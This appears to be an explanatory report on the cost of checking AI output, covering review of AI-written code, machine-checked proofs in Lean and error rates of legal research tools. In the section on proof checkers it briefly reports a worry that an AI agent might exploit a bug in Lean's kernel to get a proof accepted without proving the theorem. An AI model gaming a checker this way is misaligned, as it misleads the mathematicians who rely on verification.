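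When the logic was complicated, 15.0 percent of respondents said they would trust AI output if the tests passed. About a fifth said they rewrite some of an AI's logic to check it, compared with 11.1 percent who do so for human code. This check takes a lot of work because the checking ratio approaches 1 for the rewritten part.

### How long review takes

Company records are less reassuring than the surveys, which record what reviewers say they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer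 fell from 39 to 21 percent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects.

The decline in human review may be specific to that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that, throughout the study, people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor.

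He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. They compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. The measure is elapsed time, so waiting over a weekend adds two days even if the reviewer reads the pull request in ten minutes.

Elapsed time can also make AI-written changes look quicker to check than human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median time to merge an AI agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, but stayed below the median for human changes in every month. That comparison doesn't adjust for the size or author of the change, and many of the agents' changes weren't reviewed at all. Studies also disagree about the number of exchanges between reviewer and author. *Human-AI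 Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference at their company.

None of these studies measures how many minutes a person spends reading an AI-written patch. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Fifty-six percent said they now spend more effort on whether a change addresses the right problem, and 15 percent disagreed. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that individual tasks have become harder to time because many developers now run AI agents on several at once. A team can calculate its own checking ratio by recording, as METR's maintainers did, the minutes spent on each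 review and an estimate of the minutes needed to write the patch from scratch.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a "Verification Tax", which is the total cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. It looks similar to the checking ratio but can mislead, because it rises when generation gets cheaper. If a patch costs $2 to generate and $60 to check and correct, the tax is 30. If the cost of generation falls to $1, the tax doubles to 60, although checking takes no more work. The checking ratio stays the same because it leaves out the cost of generation.

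The form of a patch affects how long it takes to check. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes AI agents that draft repairs for XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. By default, the agents often changed hundreds of lines, which were slow and tiring to review. When they had to produce small patches, each with a minimal test that failed because of the bug, an expert could confirm in seconds that the bug was real. The failing test works like the certificates described earlier, but it proves only that the bug exists, so the maintainer still has to judge the repair.

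Meta saves reviewers' time by letting some changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. Changes from AI tools with a good record qualify if they rank in the safer half, and those from other automated tools only if they rank in the safest fifth. An AI reviewer must then classify everything in the change as safe, and the change must pass automated checks. Meta has merged more than 331,000 changes this way. It undid them a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. But the system picked these changes because they looked safe, so the lower rates don't show that its checks are as good as a human reviewer's.

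## Checking mathematical answers and proofs

A correct mathematical proof covers every case, whereas tests show only that a program works on the inputs someone tried. But checking a proof can take anything from minutes to months. How long checking takes depends largely on whether the AI system produces a number, a counterexample, a proof in ordinary language or a proof that a computer can check.

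### Answers with a known key

Textbook exercises and competition problems usually come with an answer key. A person can compare an AI's answer with the key in a second, and a program can do the same for thousands of problems. If the key gives 1/4, the program also has to accept 0.25 and 2/8, or it will mark correct answers wrong.

A match with a known correct answer confirms the answer but not the method. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. A flawed method doesn't matter to someone who only needs the number, but it does to anyone who plans to reuse the method.

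A reader without an answer key can sometimes check an answer by substituting it into the problem. Suppose an AI system is asked to solve $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6 = 0$ and returns 1 and 2. Substituting each number takes a few seconds and confirms that both are solutions, but it does not reveal that the system left out the third solution, 3.

### Counterexamples

Many conjectures are about infinitely many objects, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove one. The counterexample is a certificate in the sense described earlier, because the checker only has to confirm that it contradicts the conjecture.

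The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant, a formula built from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map gives neighbouring points different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so no two points, however far apart, have the same output.

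On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. It takes three numbers and returns three:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Half of the check is to find two points with the same output. The point $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ gives $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, since every term except the first $z$ vanishes. For the point $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, so the first output is

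$$\left(-\tfrac12\right)^3\cdot\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right) = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14.$$

The other two outputs are again 0. Nobody can reverse the map, because the two points have the same output.

The other half is to show that the determinant is constant. This takes nine derivatives and some lengthy multiplication. The result could contain terms up to degree 18, with about 1,300 coefficients that all have to cancel. They do, and the determinant is −2 everywhere. The algebra is tedious by hand but easy for a computer, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for it.

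In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" and considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry with the same date as the announcement.

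### Proofs in ordinary language

Some conjectures can't be disproved by one calculation. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It concerns how fast this number grows as points are added, so no single arrangement can refute it. A disproof has to describe ever larger arrangements and prove that they all contain enough such pairs. An internal OpenAI model produced such a disproof in May 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

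Someone reading a proof has to check that each step follows from the earlier ones. When the proof relies on a published theorem, the reader also has to look up the theorem and confirm that its conditions hold. Even a small error can invalidate a proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three.

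Expert readers can also accept a wrong proof. In the forum thread *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, Fabricius (2021) wrote that an expert committee in India had accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after a year-long review. Fifteen minutes later, the mathematician Patrick Massot replied that the error had been well known for years.

Measurements of how long experts spend reading proofs are hard to find. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts. AdaBoost combines many weak classification rules into a strong one. In each round it picks the rule that does best on the weighted training examples, then gives more weight to the examples that this rule got wrong. In 2012 researchers asked whether the weights always approach a repeating cycle. Wang's counterexample has 2,500 examples and eight rules.

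The proof that AdaBoost's weights never approach a cycle on these examples combines a written argument with a program that checks sixteen finite statements in exact arithmetic, because running AdaBoost for a million rounds wouldn't prove it. A second program rechecks the main inequalities with different software, but both programs follow the same specification, so a mistake in it would affect both. Wang lists each of the sixteen statements next to the part of the proof that uses it, so that readers can compare them.

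Wang's log records 64 hours of response time from the model GPT-5.4 Pro, including 12 hours and 30 minutes for verification. Wang doesn't count the hours that people worked. In elapsed time, people and models spent roughly two weeks developing the construction, and verifying it took over a month. Wang says that reviewing the argument took longer than producing it with the models, mainly because the models' write-ups had gaps and ambiguities.

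Wang also thinks reviewing the proof took far less work than finding it without AI would have, since the problem had been open for nearly 15 years. If so, the checking ratio was well below 1, even though checking took up most of the project. Later models simplified the argument, for example by cutting the number of training examples from $10^{30}$ to 2,500 and halving the number of regions that needed checking.

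### What Lean checks and what it leaves to a person

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean takes over the line-by-line reading, but anyone who wants to rely on the result still has four questions to answer:

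1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, without gaps or added assumptions?
4. Is the proof valid, or did it pass because of a bug in Lean?

Compiling a small file takes little effort, but AI systems can write enormous ones. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from other files, because compiling AI-written code could in theory delete them.

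Lean code can compile even when a proof has gaps, because Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. In *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2 and points out that it would work for any other statement. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The one-line command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any `sorry`. Most ordinary proofs depend on no more than three standard axioms.

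The first question needs a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove that there are infinitely many primes, or in other words that for every number $n$ there is a prime larger than $n$. It returns this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem infinitely_many_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → p.Prime :=
  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
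```

The proof is valid, but the arrow means "if … then", so the theorem is only that for every $n$ there is a number $p$ that is prime *if* it is larger than $n$. The proof uses zero for $p$. Zero is never larger than $n$, so the proof doesn't need to show anything about primes. The correct statement has `∧`, meaning "and", in place of the arrow, and proving it requires an argument about primes, such as Euclid's.

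A mistranslation can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard shows a Lean version that omits the word "positive". That version is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. A very short proof of its negation would compile, and someone who looked only at the theorem's name could conclude that Fermat was wrong.

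The error can also be in a definition. *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean proof, "verified without sorry", that another condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A reader soon pointed to a line that its comment described as a stub for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. A proof about a stub can be valid without establishing anything about the real function.

How long this part of the check takes depends on the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Any mathematician who knows Lean can spot the mistake in the two-line Fermat statement. But Buzzard also describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks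 of a large class of symmetries. The definitions needed for its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong list of groups would probably make the theorem false.

Sometimes the Lean code proves less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Even when the theorems match, a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the AI system may have repaired a mistake while translating the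 proof into Lean.

### How mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, developed with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to referee. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, one person would need 25,000 hours to read it, or more than twelve working years.

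Checking the Lean version took about a day. The statement was the easy part to check because it was already in Mathlib and takes only a few lines of code. It is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number $s$, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2, excluding the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the zeta function has no finite value. Experts had vetted this definition long before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. That project also used the same theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, and a badly wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have caused problems in that proof.

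Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the other checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table shows the main checks.

| Check | What it is meant to rule out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Code that Lean rejects | No errors |
| List the axioms | Gaps and added assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
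| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A proof of something else | Exact match |
| Run nanoda, a separately written checker | A bug in Lean's kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| Run con-leche, a checker with its own proof of correctness | A bug in a checker or a flaw in Lean's logic | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |

The comparison used a separate file that contains the theorem statement and imports only Mathlib. Without such a file, a reader would have to search the 17 million lines for anything that changes the theorem's meaning. The con-leche run needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most laptops have, but a university department could provide it.

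The last two checks matter more than they used to. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, which led to a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who wrote the checker con-leche, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Two independently written checkers are unlikely to share a bug, and con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

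A checker can fail to reach a verdict without having found an error. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker gave no verdict on the Riemann proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Single-threaded runs of Lean's own kernel on the exported proof were still in progress on 22 November, according to Maier, although the kernel had already accepted every file in a separate run.

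On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. They know that the theorem is true, but Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from start to finish. A mathematician who hopes to use its ideas elsewhere still has to do most of the reading.

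### The cost of a formal proof

Machine checking is quick only once somebody has written the proof in a formal language, which used to take far too much work for most mathematics. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, or about 100 lines per person per working day. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a programmer spending two to three "painful weeks" on even a one-page proof of Arrow's theorem about voting systems.

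AI has removed much of this work. Anthropic's system wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written code can be much longer than necessary. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that was pruned from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The unit distance disproof also has a complete Lean version. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI directed ChatGPT to write it and announced it in June, about a month after the original result.

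AI systems can now help translate ordinary research papers into Lean too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how they helped do this for two of Taylor's joint papers within a month in early 2026. Taylor found about ten hours of Lean classes enough to check confidently that the formal versions were correct. A mathematician needs this training only once, but has to read the statements and definitions for every new paper.

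Taylor also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts that have to fit together at the end. Formalising a part as soon as it is ready can expose a mistake before the rest of the paper depends on it.

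## How often commercial legal research tools are wrong

Lawyers have no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to read the statutes and earlier court decisions that a legal answer usually rests on to check whether they support it. Several companies sell AI tools that answer legal questions and link to sources, and some used to advertise the results as free of hallucinations. If a tool were reliable enough, a lawyer could perhaps check less of its output.

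### How the tools work and why they make mistakes

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents that seem relevant to the question, and a language model receives the documents and the question and writes an answer. A model working from memory may give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure case, whereas a retrieval tool can look up the case and pass the date to the model.

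This works well when one document contains the answer, but many legal questions depend on several decisions by different courts over many years. The search mostly matches wording, while a decision's legal force depends on which court made it, when, and whether a later court overruled it. Lexis+ AI, a tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, produced the incorrect answer that police in California may make a limited search of a car without a warrant if the driver can't produce identification. The rule came from *Arturo D.*, and the answer cited *People v. Lopez* in support. Both are real cases on that subject, but the court overruled *Arturo D.* in *Lopez*, so the citation contradicts the answer.

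The model can also misread the right document. It may present one side's argument as the court's decision, or get the holding (the point of law the court decided) backwards.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe an exchange in which both the search and the answer went wrong. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a real citation. The search had probably matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short document. The answer then implied that a Judge Ellis had written the opinion, but it was written by a Judge Brinkema. The opinion wasn't notable either, since only one decision outside the case's own history had cited it. Someone who clicked the link only to check that the case existed would have found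 nothing wrong.

### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three commercial tools in spring 2024. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, makes two of them: Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-4 without access to any documents. They wrote or collected 202 queries and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later select the ones the tools got wrong. The last two columns show how often each of the two general research tools hallucinated.

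| Group | Queries | Example | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? | 20% | 34% |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | What is the rule in a region where federal appeals courts disagree? | 19% | 41% |
| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? | 18% | 23% |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a given case? | 3% | 17% |

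Westlaw gave incomplete answers to 23 of the 30 factual recall queries and Lexis+ AI to 14, which makes the low error rates on those queries less impressive.

The researchers judged whether each response was correct and whether its sources supported it. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The correct answer is yes, and *Obergefell v. Hodges* supports it because the Supreme Court recognised the right in that case. A response that cited *Miranda v. Arizona* instead would be correct but unsupported, since that case is about police questioning.

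| Response | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

A response counted as incorrect if it contained a single false statement, even one that did not affect the answer. A response that answered only part of the question still counted as correct if everything in it was true.

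The overall results were as follows. The last column leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

The last column matters most to someone deciding how far to trust an answer, because refusals and missing citations are easy to notice. By that measure, only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable than GPT-4. With 202 queries, the margin of error on the overall hallucination rates is about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw.

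Westlaw's hallucination rate was higher than that of Lexis+ AI partly because its answers were longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more claims that could be wrong. If errors were equally likely in every word, lengthening the Lexis+ AI answers to 350 words would raise their hallucination rate from 17 to about 25 percent. By this rough calculation, length explains about half of the gap.

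The tools also failed in different ways. Lexis+ AI failed to find the right documents in 47 percent of its hallucinations, compared with 20 percent for Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's. A lawyer can catch a misread case by reading it, but has to run a new search to find a case the tool missed.

Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader had no citation to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw added citations after writing the text and left out any case that its database flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard removed citations from the statements most likely to be false.

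Checking the responses took expertise, and the experts did not always agree. A fourth evaluator independently relabelled 48 responses and gave 85 percent of them the same label.

### What the vendors and other critics objected to

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Practical Law is a collection of guides, templates and checklists, and Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI is not intended for general case-law research, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawNext, a legal technology news site, called the study a comparison of apples and oranges. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the study, told LawNext that the team had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without success. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the team added the results within days. The Westlaw tool gave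 twice as many accurate answers and twice as many hallucinated ones as Ask Practical Law AI.

LexisNexis said that its own analysis showed a much lower rate and that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly. Its promise of "hallucination-free" citations covered only linked citations, and meant that the link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every query. The broader definition seems right for a lawyer, who needs the source to support the statement, but it makes the rate hard to compare with counts of invented cases.

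Thomson Reuters reported that its Westlaw tool was about 90 percent accurate on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study found more errors partly because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. It did not specify which types, and the underlying data are not public. But excluding the false-premise and factual-recall queries, which least resemble ordinary research, would raise Westlaw's hallucination rate in the study from 33 to 37 percent. Westlaw also hallucinated on 9 of 20 questions about well-established rules, such as fair use.

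The researchers agree that their figures don't estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. They chose difficult queries to test vendors' suggestion that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask the tools. Ho argued that academics should not have to provide all the evidence about products that companies sell.

The study's age has become the strongest objection to it. The rates of 17 and 33 percent come from tests run between March and May 2024, on versions of the tools that lawyers no longer use. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April of that year. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls it "foolish and cringe" to use the study against vendors in 2026, because both specialist and general tools have become much better.

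LLRX also compared old and new versions of the vendors' websites. LexisNexis retitled a post called "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" and now describes the citations as "Trustworthy" in the title. A lawyer who had relied on the original promise as a defence in court was later fined $3,500. Thomson Reuters used to say that it avoided hallucinations and now says that it reduces them.

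### Evidence about newer tools

A more recent comparison, *VLAIR* (October 2025), comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Vals AI put 200 questions from US law firms to ChatGPT and three specialist tools: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It discarded one question because of an error. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had produced it.

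The AI products scored between 78 and 81 percent for accuracy, while the lawyers scored 71 percent, according to LawNext. Graders gave partial credit, so an average of 80 percent doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The lawyers tended to write short answers, which may have lost them points for completeness, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products.

The specialist tools averaged 76 percent for the quality of their cited sources, and ChatGPT averaged 70 percent. Scores were 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

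The largest vendors are missing from these results. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. vLex entered its tool Vincent AI but withdrew it before publication, saying the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores could be higher than those of the field as a whole.

A lawyer with a new question would also find such answers harder to check than the graders did, because the lawyer would have no reference answer to compare them with. The law firms had supplied reference answers and sources because grading would have taken much longer if each question had to be researched afresh.

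In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured errors in work that people had completed with AI. According to Michigan Law (2025), the 127 law students in this randomised trial each did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that did not retrieve legal sources. The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint.

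Students using o1-preview left 11 hallucinations in their finished work, according to a passage from the trial quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime*. That is about one for every 23 assignments if every student finished. vLex advertises that its tool, Vincent, hallucinated less than the students working alone. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude more cautiously that Vincent avoids introducing additional hallucinations. With counts this small, a difference of a few errors could easily be due to chance.

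The trial's counts cannot be compared with the Stanford rates because the students could correct or discard a tool's output before submitting their work. Both AI systems also date from 2024.

Thomson Reuters published a test of its own in July 2026. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, compare the company's new model, Thomson, with leading general models on 53 research questions written by its own experts. Thomson could search Westlaw and Practical Law, while the other models searched the web. They report that Thomson gave more complete answers and backed them better with sources. The test doesn't separate the quality of the model from that of the database. An AI checker did the scoring, which the company had calibrated against its experts' judgements. For sourcing, the checker tested whether the cited documents supported each claim. A decision can support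 a claim even though a later court has overruled it, so this score alone would not rule out errors like the one about *Arturo D.*

No independent test of the current Lexis and Westlaw tools appears to have been published by December 2026. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the Stanford study covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. It also describes a brief prepared with CoCounsel that cited real cases but in which a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in April 2026. One brief is not enough to estimate how often such errors occur, but it shows that they can still get past a law office.

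### What an error rate tells a lawyer

A hallucination rate of 17 percent per query means that about one answer in six contains at least one error. The rate counts a wrong date in a minor case the same as a holding reported backwards, and it doesn't show which answers are wrong or how many of their claims are wrong.

The more answers a memo relies on, the more likely it is to contain an error, just as a longer chain of steps is more likely to contain one. If a lawyer writes a memo from ten answers, each with an independent 17 percent chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 84 percent.

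Dahn (2024), who ran product management for Westlaw, argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that the type of error matters more than the rate. In Dahn's view, a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer does little harm, since anyone who opens the source will notice, and a wrong statement often contradicts the rest of the answer. Entirely wrong answers are rarer but more dangerous, and reading the cited sources does not always expose them. Magesh and colleagues consider misleading citations more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Like Dahn, they assume that the remedy is to read the source, and they differ from Dahn mainly in how confident they are that lawyers will do so and notice the problem.

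Dahn also writes that every answer would still need checking even if only 1 percent contained errors. Lijo's model, described earlier, supports this for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Suppose that an error takes 20 minutes to find and 30 to repair, but takes up 100 hours if it reaches a court. Checking is then worthwhile whenever more than about one answer in 300 contains an error. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a tool's error rate is lower than that would take about 900 answers without an error. A perfect result on 53 questions would only show that the rate is probably below 6 percent.

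Error rates may not cover omissions either. In the Stanford study, a response could count as accurate even if it left out something relevant to the question.

A lower error rate doesn't make an individual check faster, because reading a case takes just as long when the tool has described it correctly. The lawyers in the Vals AI study took about 23 minutes to answer a question from scratch. If an AI answer cites five cases and each takes four minutes to check, checking takes 20 minutes, which gives a checking ratio of 0.87, not counting any search for missing cases. None of these studies timed how long such checks take. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one AI product for nearly a year and a half without producing hard figures for the time it saved, because checking the output took so much work.

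## Checking legal citations one by one

Because an error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong, a lawyer has to check every citation. Suppose an AI system drafts a brief for a company whose investors have lost money, and the brief contains this sentence:

> A company is not liable for a misleading forecast if it also warned investors about risks, because "statements must be analyzed in context." *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, 7 F.3d 357, 371 (3d Cir. 1993).

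The example adapts one from Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test of how well AI models check citations. The case is real and concerned the prospectus for bonds that financed the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The decision begins on page 357 of volume 7 of the Federal Reporter's third series. The pinpoint citation, 371, is the page meant to support the sentence. "3d Cir." refers to the federal appeals court that decided the case.

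A checker has six questions to answer:

1. Does the case exist?
2. Do the name and the number belong to the same case?
3. Is the decision still good law?
4. Does the pinpoint citation lead to the right page?
5. Is the quotation exact?
6. Does the case support the sentence?

### From looking up a case to reading it

To find out whether the case exists, the checker types "7 F.3d 357" into a legal database, which takes seconds. A lawyer cited "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742" and "Lay v. Holder, 729 F.3d 962" to the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court. Neither case exists, and this lookup would have exposed both, which the lawyer later described as typographical errors. Asking a chatbot or a search engine's AI does not replace the lookup. Gizmodo's *Attorney Hit With Historic Fine for Citing AI-Generated Cases* reports that Google's AI search answer confirmed fabricated cases as real.

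A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is invented. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected nearly 28,000 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, had no match for about 10 percent of them. When a lookup fails, the checker has to try a second database, usually a paid one.

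The same lookup shows whether the case name and number match. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a ChatGPT model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A mismatch can also be a typing error, as in one of the older briefs, which gave 216 F.3d 659 for a case at 276 F.3d 659. Searching for the case name usually shows whether the mismatch is a typing error.

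The casino case passes both of these checks. Whether it is still good law depends on what happened after 1993. A citator, a tool that comes with the big commercial databases, lists later decisions that cite a case and marks those that criticise or overrule it. Looking up the list is simple, but interpreting it takes legal judgment, because a later court may reject one part of a decision and leave the rest intact. Congress also passed a statute in 1995 that now covers many company forecasts, so a brief that relies only on the casino case may be out of date even though no court has overruled the case. Rodriguez (2026) lists citations to overruled decisions among the signs federal judges use to recognise AI-generated errors.

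Checking the pinpoint citation requires a copy of the decision with the official page numbers. Page 371 describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. According to Verma, the right page is 364.

Searching the decision for the quoted words takes seconds if they are there. If they are missing, the checker has to work out whether the quotation has a changed word, comes from another case or was made up. The words "statements must be analyzed in context", for example, come from *Rubinstein v. Collins*, a later decision that cites the casino case. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeal decision about a brief with false quotations, Lagesen (2026) records the opposing side's complaint that its lawyer had to bill for time spent searching for quotations that did not exist. The lawyer also re-read cases to look for rules that weren't in them.

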